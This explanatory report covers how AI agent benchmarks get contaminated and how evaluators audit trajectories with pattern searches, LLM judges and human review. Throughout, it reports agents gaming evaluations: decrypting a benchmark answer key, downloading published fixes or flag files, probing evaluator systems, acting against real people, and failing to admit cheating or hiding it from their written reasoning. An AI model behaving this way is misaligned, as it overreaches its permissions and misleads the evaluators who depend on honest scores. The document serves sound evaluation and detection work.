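Anthropic found unmarked copies hard to remove. Besides filtering on canaries, the company deleted documents that had at least five exact question-and-answer matches with a benchmark or shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with one. Rephrased questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, still got past these filters, along with official solutions and answers written by models. In one transcript, Opus 4.5 ended a faulty calculation with 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic now advises designers to put canaries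 on their benchmarks, and users to put them on the models' responses.

A single unmarked copy of a benchmark can matter more than its size suggests, because developers often train only on the web pages that an automatic classifier rates highest. *Gaperon* (2025) found that some classifiers rate benchmark questions very highly. If a developer keeps the top 5% of pages and the leaked copy is among them, the copy's share of the training data rises about 20-fold.

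None of this stops an agent from reading a marked page during a test, because the string is only text. A search tool could discard every result that contains the string, but it would have to check the full page and would still miss unmarked copies. The string is more useful after the test, when an evaluator can search the trajectories for it to find runs where the agent opened a marked file.

### Encrypting public files

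In 2023, Jacovi and colleagues advised designers to use a stronger barrier by encrypting test data before uploading it, for example in a password-protected zip file, and publishing the password next to it. They call the password a "public key", but they don't mean public-key cryptography. Ordinary compression isn't enough, because some crawlers unpack archives automatically.

The password can be public because the encryption is meant only to stop crawlers, which collect text without following instructions. Jacovi and colleagues explicitly assume that everyone involved wants clean test data and won't try to cheat. They also recommend a licence that forbids altered copies, so nobody may repost the data unencrypted, and they ask dataset hosts not to display test questions in their online viewers.

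An agent with a shell can read the instructions, find the password and run the decryption program, which a crawler can't do. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key*, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the BrowseComp benchmark during a test and decrypted its answers. Anthropic later corrected the model's BrowseComp scores.

An agent is more likely to look for a benchmark's files if it realises it is being tested. Snorkel AI (2026) checked for signs of this awareness in runs on 50 tasks from its coding benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench. It found them in 49% of runs by Claude Fable 5, 16.7% by Claude Opus 4.8, 6% by Claude Sonnet 5 and 2% by GPT-5.5. Agents that showed these signs tended to look for an existing solution. Noticing a test is easier than identifying which test it is, so these figures don't show how often a model could find the right file.

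Encryption is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and keeps the answers out of ordinary search results. An agent may come across a plain-text copy by accident, but decrypting a file takes several deliberate steps that are easy to recognise in a log. However, encryption protects only the designer's own copy. The leaks that Pang and colleagues' agents found on BrowseComp may have included copies or quotations that other people had posted in plain text.

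A designer could publish the encrypted file and give the password only to approved evaluators. An agent that found the file would be unable to read it, but any evaluator could leak the password or the decrypted data. Restricting the password would also give up the openness that led Jacovi and colleagues to publish theirs.

### Private test sets

A designer who wants real secrecy has to keep the answers off the public web. One way is to publish the questions and keep the answers on a server that returns only a score. The other is to keep the whole test private, so only the host can run it.

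Hiding only the answers is the weaker protection. Jacovi and colleagues point out that anyone can collect the published questions and have people answer them, perhaps without knowing that they belong to a benchmark. Scoring servers also cost money to run and tend to shut down. Across five randomly chosen datasets with scoring servers, an average of 4.2 models per dataset had skipped the server and reported results on the development questions, whose answers were public.

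ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which a model must work out a rule from a few examples, keeps its main test private. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 states that the model trained on the public puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1. Its score on those puzzles would therefore mean little. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the model on private puzzles and reported a score of 94%. SWE-Bench Pro also has public and private tasks.

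Keeping the tasks private doesn't necessarily hide the answers. If a task comes from an open-source bug, the host can withhold its description and tests, but the fix stays on the project's website. *Benchmark Contamination* describes the same problem in medicine. A private benchmark built from published case reports is compromised from the start, because the reports are already on the web. The paper lists five ways in which the answer can reach a model:

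- The test question itself is in the training data.
- The document behind the question is in the training data.
- The training data includes later events that settled the question.
- The training data contains many similar questions, so the model can follow a familiar pattern.
- The agent looks up the answer during the run.

A private test set keeps the benchmark's answers off the web, but an agent can still find the original fix there if the code is public. SWE-Bench Pro takes some of its tasks from startups' private code, which keeps the fixes for those tasks off the web too.

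#### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't correct mistakes in tasks they can't read. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired or retired most of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. The private tasks may well have similar faults, but only the host can check for them.

Readers also have to trust that the host ran every model under the same conditions and gave no developer early access. The host can reduce the need for trust by letting an independent reviewer inspect the private tasks, or by publishing them after retiring them. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test set in advance, so that when the tasks are released, anyone can check whether the host changed them.

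Testing a closed model through an API also reveals the questions to the model's provider. Jacovi and colleagues warn that after a single test, the provider may keep the questions and use them for training. A provider that wants to exclude them may not know that they belong to a benchmark. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to refuse to test any model whose provider offers no way to exclude data from training.

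In March 2023, OpenAI already offered to keep data from some API calls out of training, but not text entered in ChatGPT. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 lists data from Claude users who have opted in as one of the training sources. Evaluators should therefore check the terms of the exact service and account they use for the test. Even then, outsiders can't verify that the provider follows those terms.

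Besides the question, the model provider receives each file the agent opens, each command's output and the finished patch as part of the conversation. If the patch passes, the provider has received a working solution, though it may not know that. The hidden tests stay private if the harness runs them separately. On research questions, if an LLM judge runs on a provider's servers, that provider also receives the stored answer. Running an open-weight judge on the evaluator's own machines avoids this.

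### Tasks without a public solution

*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) notes that Huang and colleagues, who built DeepSWE, never merged their reference solutions into the projects. An agent will therefore not find these solutions by searching a project's later commits, pull requests and package releases.

But the solutions aren't secret. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* page directs evaluators to a public GitHub repository, where each task folder includes the reference solution and the hidden tests. The harness keeps both away from the agent, but an agent with open network access could download them. This is a good reason to run the benchmark offline, and Epoch AI says DeepSWE is run that way.

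Datacurve could remove the reference patches from the public folder without affecting the scores. The tests check how the finished program behaves, and the patches are there only so reviewers can check the tasks. Removing them would make that review harder. It would also hide only part of the answer, because anyone who runs the benchmark needs the tests, which reveal much of what the code has to do.

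Original tasks can also lose their protection if a project's developers later add a similar feature themselves. For example, one DeepSWE task involves adding streaming of JSON data to httpx, a Python library for web requests. If httpx's developers add a similar feature, their code will become a public solution, although it may not pass DeepSWE's tests. Writing tasks is also slow and expensive, which limits how many a team can produce and how often it can replace them.

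### Questions about recent events

Designers of search benchmarks can ask about facts too recent to be in the model's training data. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) contains 335 questions, each of which depends on something published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from six regularly updated sources on news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes.

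Choosing recent facts wasn't enough, because a widely reported event can enter a model within days through later training. The team therefore kept only obscure facts and removed any whose answer might change. Writers then built a question around each remaining fact, and reviewers discarded the question if older pages could replace all the recent evidence. Three people also searched for the answer to each question, and the team dropped the question if any of them found it within 30 minutes.

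Without search, every model tested scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp. On BrowseComp, one model answered 44.5% of the questions without search in at least one of four attempts. With search, the agents scored 25 to 40 points lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp. People needed about as much effort on both, which suggests that the new questions aren't simply harder and that part of the BrowseComp scores comes from memory.

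The paper justifies the 90-day window by saying that it is longer than the usual delay in collecting training data. This reasoning seems backwards. If a model's training data ended 30 days before the test, that data could include facts that are 60 days old. The window works only if the delay is longer than 90 days, which it often is in practice. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, about nine months after its web training data ended in May 2025. The scores without search are better evidence that the window worked for the models in the study.

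The protection weakens as soon as newer models appear. LiveBrowseComp came out in May 2026, so a model trained on data up to August 2026 could have seen both the facts and the questions. In 2023, Jacovi and colleagues made the same objection to all new data, warning that it starts an expensive "cat-and-mouse game".

Automation can make it cheaper to replace questions. In *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), three cooperating AI agents look for recent information and turn it into questions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.2% of them with tools and 9.0% without. The score without tools is well above LiveBrowseComp's 2%, perhaps because some EvoBrowseComp questions use recent information only as a clue and have an older answer. The results also come from different models, so the comparison is rough.

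Asking about recent facts doesn't stop an agent from finding leaked answers during the run. LiveBrowseComp is available on Hugging Face under its own name, and Han and colleagues found search agents retrieving other benchmarks from that site. An agent that finds a copy of the dataset with the answers can respond without doing the research.

### Recent bugs

New bugs appear constantly, so coding benchmarks can be renewed automatically. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that began with about 450,000 pull requests and produced 21,336 working tasks from 3,468 repositories. A language model worked out how to install each project, and the system then validated the tasks much as SWE-bench does.

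Some models scored far lower on the new tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V3-0324, for example, solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% of the SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated the older scores. But people had checked the SWE-bench Verified tasks, while SWE-rebench relied on a model that was only 67% accurate at judging whether the tests were fair, so faulty tests or unclear descriptions may explain part of the gap.

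The leaderboard marks a result as potentially contaminated if any of the tasks are older than the model's release. Even new tasks can trigger this warning. In the spring 2026 version of SWE-rebench (2026), the newest set came from February and the entry for GPT-5.4 is dated 5 March, so every task in that set was too old for the model under the site's rule. The rule is stricter than necessary, since training data usually ends months before a release, but it doesn't depend on developers to report when their data ends.

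Frequent renewal also makes the sets small. The February set had 57 tasks. For a model that solves 65% of them, the choice of tasks alone gives a standard error of about six percentage points, and the scores of the top 20 entries spanned only 7.3 points. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this error suggests, because all the models were tested on the same tasks, but the exact order of the leading models is still not very reliable.

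Benchmarks meant to stay current can still become outdated. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) planned monthly updates for SWE-bench-Live, which began with 1,319 tasks. They also made a fixed set of 300 tasks from issues that users opened between October 2024 and March 2025. In November 2026, *DARE* (2026), a study of automatic program repair, still used this fixed set for its "more recently collected" tasks. These tasks are newer than the original SWE-bench tasks, but the newest issue was about 20 months old by then, and all of them came from before the end of Opus 4.6's training data.

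Even a new task from either benchmark has a public answer, because both follow SWE-bench and use only issues that a pull request has already resolved. SWE-rebench's leaderboard links to the pull requests so that readers can inspect the tasks.

SWE-rebench turns off web search for Claude Code and Codex. The coding agent Junie had no such setting, so the team checked by hand that its runs hadn't relied on web search "beyond the task's original GitHub repository". But the project published the fix in that repository, so the check could miss the most direct leak. Even with search turned off, an agent can download the fix through a shell unless the container's network is closed.

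An evaluator could test agents on bugs that have no public fix by running the agents while the issues are still open. The evaluator would save the agents' patches, wait for each project to merge its own fix, and then grade the patches with the project's new tests. Agents couldn't recall or look up the final fix, though somebody may already have suggested a solution in the discussion. The results could take months, many issues would never get a fix, and nobody could later repeat the test under the same conditions with a newer model.

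### Protections and threats

The table splits leaks during the run into two threats, because a protection can hide the benchmark's own files while the original fix stays public.

| Protection | The answer was in the training data | The agent finds a copy of the benchmark | The agent finds the original fix or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Helps if the copy keeps the string and developers filter on it | No protection, unless the search tool filters on it too | No protection |
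| Encryption with a published password | Keeps out crawlers, but not plain-text copies | Prevents accidental finds only | No protection |
| Public questions, answers on a server | Helps until others publish answers | Helps until others publish answers | No protection |
| Fully private test | Helps until the test leaks or a provider trains on it | Helps until the test leaks | No protection if the fix or source is public |
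| Original task, solution published with the benchmark | Helps only for models trained before publication | No protection | Helps until the project adds a similar feature |
| Original task, solution withheld | Helps until a solution leaks | Hides the solution, but not any published tests | Helps until the project adds a similar feature |
| Question about a recent fact | Helps only for models trained before the fact appeared | No protection if the answers are public | Not a leak, because finding the source is the task |
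| Recent bug with a merged fix | Helps only for models trained before the fix appeared | No protection if the tasks are public | No protection |

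## Auditing trajectories for retrieved answers

Every protection described so far can fail without anyone noticing, so evaluators also have to check what the agents did. They can rarely read every trajectory. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes an early study of 71 security tasks that produced 6,390 trajectories, many of them as long as a novel.

A practical audit runs cheap automatic checks on every trajectory, has LLM judges read the runs, and leaves the doubtful cases to people.

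### Step 1: Keep the records

An auditor can find only what the harness saved. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe an audit method called HackDetect, which needs four records for each run:

- the task's rules, including what the agent may use and what should stay hidden from it
- the trajectory, with every command, web address and file the agent touched
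- the submitted patch or answer
- the grader's output and score

For web tasks, the harness should also save the text of each page as the agent received it, because the page may change before anyone checks it.

The log should also include the agent's complete instructions. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues audited ForgeCode's runs on Terminal-Bench. One task asked the agent to work out from a dataset which variables influence others. In all five passes, the agent wrote down the correct answer without analysing the data and attributed the answer to its guidelines. ForgeCode's software had loaded those guidelines into the agent's instructions from a file that the published logs didn't show. Stein and colleagues concluded that the developers had supplied the answers, while Terminal-Bench attributes the file to the agent. A log of how the file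 was created would have shown which account was right.

Commercial research agents often reveal even less. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* reports that only the visited addresses, some summaries and the final answers were available for those agents. The researchers had to compare the visited pages with the questions and confirm each leak by hand.

These records should include the network log. In one misconfigured task that was impossible to solve, an agent tried to reach the evaluator's systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert at AISI. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during another evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

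Publishing the logs lets other people check them. CAISI points out that SWE-bench's public collection of logs let users assess the effect of the git history leak after it was discovered. However, logs can contain answers, so it may be safer to share them on request.

### Step 2: Search for addresses and commands

A simple program can search every log for suspicious patterns. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) used one to audit 1,518 runs on 23 Cybench challenges. The program picked out web searches that contained words such as "writeup" or the name of the original competition, and commands that read a flag file, searched the whole disk for one or opened the evaluator's files.

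For coding tasks, the patterns should include the project's address on a code host, downloads of its package, `git fetch`, `git log --all` and `git fsck`, which can list commits that no branch points to. Ludwig and colleagues gave their judges similar examples.

These patterns raise many false alarms. In a security challenge, `cat /flag` is cheating if it finds the flag in the agent's own container, but it may be the intended last step if the agent has broken into the target machine. In a coding task, `git show` can display a later commit or an old one that the agent is allowed to read. The program can distinguish the two by checking whether the commit is an ancestor of the base commit. Kouremetis and colleagues deliberately kept their patterns broad and left the false alarms to later steps.

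The search misses any source that nobody put on the list. It also can't tell whether the agent used what it found.

### Step 3: Compare the texts

For research questions, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* finds the longest unbroken stretch of text that a page shares with the question, then divides its length by the length of the question. A page that contains the whole question word for word scores 1.

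This measure is sensitive to small changes. Suppose a 300-character question gives a patient's age, 45, in the middle. If a web copy has 46 instead, the longest shared stretch is only about 150 characters and the score falls to 0.5. Counting many short matches would be less sensitive to such changes. Even a perfect score shows only that the page contains the question, so the auditor still has to check whether it gives the answer.

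For coding tasks, an auditor can search the output of every command for distinctive lines from the reference patch. If one appears before the agent has written it, and it isn't in the original code, the agent has probably seen the fix. This check misses an agent that downloads a patch file and applies it without displaying it, but the command search in step 2 should catch that.

An auditor can also compare the agent's patch with the reference patch. The script that SWE-bench described in November 2025 removes comments and ignores files that the reference patch doesn't change. It then checks whether every block of changes in the reference patch appears word for word in the agent's patch.

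Some exact matches are normal, presumably because many fixes are only a line or two long. The average submission to SWE-bench Verified matched the reference on 6.7% of tasks, or about 34 of 500, and the highest normal rate was 13%. The team decided to question any submission above 20%.

One submission, from an agent called Honeycomb, had a far higher match rate of 78.7%. That was higher than the share of tasks the agent had solved, which made little sense if it had copied correct fixes. The uploaded file contained 2,236 patches instead of 500, apparently because somebody had uploaded a file meant for the full SWE-bench, with reference patches mixed in by mistake. Only 16 of the 500 patches that counted matched exactly (3.2%), so the error had not raised the official score. Auditors should therefore check for file errors before accusing anyone.

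The script can also miss real copying. If an agent changes a variable name in a copied patch, the script no longer finds a match. The 20% threshold also allows a good deal of copying, since a submission with the usual 34 matches could include 60 more copied patches and still have fewer than 100. The script recognises comments only by Python's `#` sign, so it would need changes for other languages.

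### Step 4: Have LLM judges read the runs

An LLM judge can trace what an agent did with a page or a file. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system with three reviewer models. Each receives the trajectory, the score, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating on that benchmark. The list includes examples of what to flag and what to ignore, plus an "other" category for anything new.

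For each kind of cheating it finds, a reviewer gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages. It can mark a run as an "unintended solution" if the cheating led directly to the pass. CAISI averages the reviewers' confidence and reports cases that average at least 5. It doesn't explain how it counts a reviewer that finds nothing. If that counts as zero, a case found by only one reviewer is never reported, because even a confidence of 10 averages 3.3 across three reviewers.

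CAISI first made its reviewers deliberately overcautious, for example by asking them to flag every internet search, then narrowed the rules after people had read the results. Disagreements between reviewers showed where the rules were unclear. The reviewers often treated legitimate ways of finding a flag as cheating, but became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution.

CAISI also tells its reviewers whether the run passed, because they struggled to work this out from the log. Jain showed Cursor's auditor the task and the full trajectory but hid the result, so a pass couldn't make the auditor more likely to flag the run. Hiding the result makes sense when the judge only has to decide whether the agent retrieved the fix, but a judge that has to decide whether the retrieval led to the pass needs to know the result. Jain doesn't report how often the auditor was wrong.

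The judge in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* follows a much narrower rule. It counts a page as a leak only if the page repeats long stretches of the question word for word alongside the correct answer. A similar question about a patient of a different age doesn't count, and neither does a medical guideline from which the agent could deduce the answer. This prevents many false alarms, but it can miss a lightly reworded copy.

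Any judge has trouble with long runs. Kouremetis and colleagues read several hundred logs by hand and found that their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed more cheating in logs of over 100 messages. In one case, it overlooked a disk-wide search for flag files at step 200. The average run in the study had about 111 messages, so many were long enough to be affected. Because of these misses, the team added the pattern search from step 2 and had the judge reconsider any action that only the search had flagged.

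*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises splitting long logs into parts and making the judge cite the passage it relies on. HackDetect gives its judge one suspicious event at a time, with the surrounding context, and automatically rejects any verdict that cites an event or line that doesn't exist.

A verdict can be doubtful even when the evidence cited for it is genuine. Shao and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to find a short sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that sorts any input. The agent submitted the published optimal solution, and its log contained no sign that it had worked this out. HackDetect's judge flagged the run as exploiting a publicly available answer, but the agent may have reproduced the solution from its training data.

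### What the accuracy figures mean

On MedQA, annotators reviewed only the 39 search steps that the judge for *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* had flagged. They confirmed 37, a precision of 94.87% (the paper's main text gives 94.85%). This figure doesn't measure how many leaks the judge missed.

Annotators checked the first 160 Medbullets questions. Every case the judge had flagged was a real leak (100% precision), and it had found 83.3% of the leaks (its recall). The judge flagged only ten search steps in all of Medbullets, so 83.3% must mean five leaks out of six or ten out of 12. With so few cases, the true recall could easily be 60% or 95%.

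High recall can also be meaningless without the false-alarm rate. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs from a simulated customer support desk. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with four kinds of fault. But these faults hadn't changed the reply, so the judge saw the same text as in the correct runs and flagged those just as often. Its apparent recall was only its false-alarm rate. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of those faults and none of 100 correct runs.

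Ludwig and colleagues classify each run by a majority vote of three judges, and count it as an attempt to cheat if all three disagree. Human annotators reviewed 400 runs by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 100 in each of four settings. The judges' verdicts matched theirs in 87.8% of runs on whether the agent had attempted to cheat and in 82.3% on whether it had succeeded. The table shows the verdicts on success.

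| Setting | Both found success | Only the human did | Only the judges did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No originality instruction, network on | 86 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| No originality instruction, network off | 12 | 12 | 18 | 58 |
| Originality instruction, network on | 10 | 23 | 0 | 67 |
| Originality instruction, network off | 3 | 8 | 3 | 86 |

Overall, the judges found 111 of the 156 successes the humans had marked (71%). They did very well with the network on and no instruction, where most of the cheating involved visible downloads. With the originality instruction and the network on, they agreed with the humans in 77 runs, but high agreement is easy to reach when most runs are honest. They missed 23 of the 33 successes in that condition, so the very low cheating rates they reported under that instruction are probably too low.

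Most of the cheating the judges found under the instruction was recall from training, which is harder to detect than a download. The overall figure of 82.3% may therefore considerably understate how well the judges find retrieved answers.

The human verdicts are also uncertain. Two of the paper's authors annotated the runs, but only one judged each run, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed. The authors also favoured tasks whose results differed between settings, which may have made the sample unusually hard to judge.

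The three judges were also the models the study was testing, so each model voted on its own runs. Dubois and colleagues warn that judges sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models. It is safer to use judges from other model families, or at least to check whether the results change without each model's vote on its own runs.

### Step 5: Compare runs with each other

A judge that reads one run at a time can't detect that several runs contain the same unexplained answer. Meerkat, a tool by Stein and colleagues, groups similar runs and then has an agent search the whole collection. The agent can skip large groups of ordinary runs and compare the suspicious ones.

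It isn't clear how much this helps find cheating. Stein and colleagues compared Meerkat with a judge that read each run separately, using two sets of runs with known verdicts, ImpossibleBench and TRACE. They measured average precision, which is 1 if every cheating run ranks above every honest one. In collections of 100 runs, with Qwen3.5 as the model, Meerkat scored 0.89 on ImpossibleBench and the judge scored 0.79. On TRACE, Meerkat scored slightly lower than the judge, 0.48 to 0.52.

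The choice of model can matter more. In ForgeCode's runs, Stein and colleagues confirmed two tasks in which the agent had used a supplied answer. Meerkat found neither with GPT-5.4-mini and one with GPT-5.4. With Claude Opus 4.6, it found both and raised only one false alarm. Evaluators therefore need to retest an audit tool whenever they change its model.

### Step 6: Have people review the flagged runs

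Stein and colleagues also used Meerkat on 464 successful Cybench runs from a public collection, and checked by hand the 36 it flagged. In 16 of them, the agent had passed by using a published solution. In another 11, the agent had tried to cheat and failed, but then solved the challenge legitimately. The remaining nine were entirely legitimate. Without the manual review, the audit would have reported more than twice as many retrieved solves as there were.

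Stein and colleagues write that Meerkat found nearly four times as many cases as previous audits, based on its 16 cases and the four that CAISI had reported. The two audits covered different runs by different models, so the comparison doesn't show that Meerkat is four times as good at finding cheating. Stein and colleagues also don't report a systematic check of the runs that Meerkat left unflagged, so its recall on Cybench is unknown.

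#### A worked example

False alarms matter most when retrieval is rare. Suppose an evaluator audits 1,000 runs, and the agent retrieved the answer in 3% of them. The judge detects 83% of those runs, close to the Medbullets figure, and wrongly flags 2% of the clean runs.

| | Answer retrieved | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 951 | 956 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

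The judge wrongly flags only 2% of clean runs, but 43% of its flags are false alarms because clean runs far outnumber runs with retrieval. An evaluator who reported all 44 flagged runs would put the retrieval rate at 4.4% and wrongly accuse the agent of cheating in 19 of them. By reading those 44 logs, which is far less work than reading all 1,000, the evaluator could remove the false alarms. The reported rate would then be 2.5%, which is too low because the judge missed five cases.

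At a retrieval rate of 30%, the same judge would raise 249 correct flags and only 14 false alarms. These figures support CAISI's suggestion that evaluators could let a judge automatically mark runs as failed if rule-breaking is common, and otherwise find and discard the affected runs by hand.

The evaluator also needs a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, the judge would wrongly flag about 35 of the 970 clean runs in the example, more than the number of real cases it found. Evaluators need to test a judge on several hundred clean runs before relying on it to find something rare.

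Reviewers should also read some unflagged runs. A random sample is an inefficient way to find missed cases, because a sample of 100 from the 956 runs would contain none of the five missed cases more than half the time. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, and at agents that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Passing runs with an exact copy of the reference patch are also worth reading. A targeted sample like this can't be used to estimate how many cases the judge missed overall, so the evaluator also needs a random sample.

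#### What the reviewer has to decide

HackDetect requires evidence of three things before it counts a score as misleading: the agent could reach the answer, it used the answer, and the resulting work earned credit. An agent hasn't gained from a leak if it opens a leaked patch but submits something unrelated, or if it copies an answer that the grader rejects. Reviewers should still record these runs as attempts, since the same behaviour may succeed on another task.

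Dubois and colleagues recommend that reviewers give their own verdict before seeing the judge's. Unclear cases need at least two reviewers. CAISI stores the human verdicts so it can reuse them to test later versions of its tool.

### Why audits of the same benchmark disagree

Published cheating rates for Cybench differ widely. Stein and colleagues report cheating in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues put CAISI's result at about 0.3% of logs, but their own study found cheating in 37.1% of passes when the agent was not told to avoid it.

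Part of the difference comes from what each audit counted. Kouremetis and colleagues count a pass as cheated if the agent tried to cheat at any point, even if it later solved the challenge properly. Under that rule, Stein and colleagues would also count the 11 runs with failed attempts, which would raise their rate from 3.4% to 5.8%.

The rest probably comes mainly from the runs. Kouremetis and colleagues gave their agents web search tools and used only medium-difficulty challenges. They also counted searches for flags inside the agent's own container. An audit result is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditors state which runs they examined, whether they counted attempts or successes, and which tools the agents had.

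### Hidden reasoning and self-reports

In July 2026, AISI published an analysis of cheating in its security evaluations. An LLM monitor labelled both whole runs and individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cases that staff had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor misses some cases, AISI treats the results as minimum figures.

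All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, so an auditor can't safely skip either weak or strong models.

The agents' written reasoning was unreliable evidence of cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 varies how much reasoning it writes, and it rarely wrote any about the action that counted as cheating. AISI excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from this part of the analysis because it couldn't see their full reasoning. In some other runs, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

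A judge that relies on the agent's reasoning will catch more cheating by models that show their reasoning than by models that hide or summarise it, which can make comparisons between models unfair. An evaluator can test for this by removing the reasoning from all the logs and running the judge again. If the ranking of the models changes, the judge should base its verdicts only on the commands, pages and files.

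Asking the agent afterwards isn't reliable either, because the models in AISI's tests didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts. A reviewer can use an admission to find the right part of the log, but an agent that mentions nothing needs the same audit as any other.

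## Telling the agent not to look up the answer

The easiest protection to add is a rule in the agent's instructions. It is also the only one an evaluator can use during the run against answers the model remembers from training. Ludwig and colleagues measured how well such a rule works, alone and combined with a closed network.

### The same tasks with and without a rule

The three models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and the tasks were the 300 in SWE-bench Multilingual and the 113 in DeepSWE. Each model attempted every task three times in each of four settings, with or without the rule and with the network on or off. That makes almost 15,000 runs. The containers held no later commits in any setting.

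The harness's ordinary instructions neither allow nor forbid looking for an existing fix. The added rule calls for an original solution and lists largely the same limits the judges apply, including the ban on recall. It ends with a warning that the evaluators will discard even a correct solution if the agent looks for outside help.

With the network on and no rule against looking up the known answer, GLM-5.3-Flash passed 87.7% of its SWE-bench Multilingual runs and tried to get the answer in 84.7%. Turning off the network lowered the pass rate to 75.1%, but the attempt rate only to 83.3%. Leaving the network on and adding the rule lowered the pass rate by almost as much, to 75.3%, and cut the attempt rate to 9.8%.

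The table gives results for all three models on SWE-bench Multilingual, as percentages of runs. "Passed with the answer" means the judges found a successful attempt and the patch passed the tests.

| Model | Measure | No rule, network on | No rule, network off | Rule, network on | Rule, network off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Passed | 80.6 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 73.1 |
| | Tried to get the answer | 60.7 | 58.7 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
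| | Passed with the answer | 35.7 | 15.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Passed | 87.7 | 75.1 | 75.3 | 75.0 |
| | Tried to get the answer | 84.7 | 83.3 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| | Passed with the answer | 63.9 | 18.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Passed | 89.6 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 79.0 |
| | Tried to get the answer | 90.1 | 91.0 | 13.8 | 13.2 |
| | Passed with the answer | 72.1 | 26.3 | 5.7 | 6.6 |

The rule almost completely stopped the agents from going online for the fix. With the network on, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to reach the project's public code in 65.3% of runs without the rule and 0.2% with it (about two runs out of 900). For the other two models, the rate fell from 30.2% and 67.8% to zero. These figures are fairly reliable, because a download leaves a visible command in the log.

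The effect on recall is much less certain. Turning off the network had raised the share of runs in which GLM-5.3-Flash successfully used remembered code from 13.1% to 23.4%, so the model seems to have replaced some downloads with recall. Adding the rule then lowered that share to 4.3%, but the pass rate hardly moved. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next even passed about two points more often offline with the rule than without it. (The paper's text says that the rule lowered pass rates on this benchmark by 0.1 to 12.7 points, which overlooks these two increases.)

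The models may have solved those tasks without recalling the fix. Or they may have kept recalling it but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, where the judges look for signs of recall. The human check gives some support to the second explanation, since the judges missed most of the successful cheating that people found in runs with the rule and the network on. Comparing the models' patches with the reference patches could show which explanation is right. If they resemble the reference as closely with the rule as without it, the models are probably still using what they remember.

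### Many attempts on DeepSWE, but little gain

The agents also searched often on DeepSWE, although its solutions were never merged into the projects.

| Model | Measure | No rule, network on | No rule, network off | Rule, network on | Rule, network off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Passed | 44.5 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 44.8 |
| | Tried to get the answer | 89.1 | 86.7 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| | Passed with the answer | 7.7 | 7.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
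| GLM-5.3-Flash | Passed | 65.5 | 64.0 | 59.9 | 64.9 |
| | Tried to get the answer | 55.5 | 56.6 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| | Passed with the answer | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Passed | 62.2 | 57.8 | 59.9 | 58.7 |
| | Tried to get the answer | 74.6 | 73.5 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| | Passed with the answer | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Frequent attempts to look up the answer are poor evidence that a score is inflated. DeepSeek-V4-Flash tried to do so in 89.1% of its DeepSWE runs, but it obtained an answer and passed in only 7.7% of the runs.

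With the network on, the judges put 5.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's runs in a category that includes finding hidden task files or newer copies of the code outside the repository. With the network off, that figure fell to zero, so these finds apparently depended on downloads. The downloads may have come from DeepSWE's public repository, which contains the reference solutions, but the paper doesn't identify the source.

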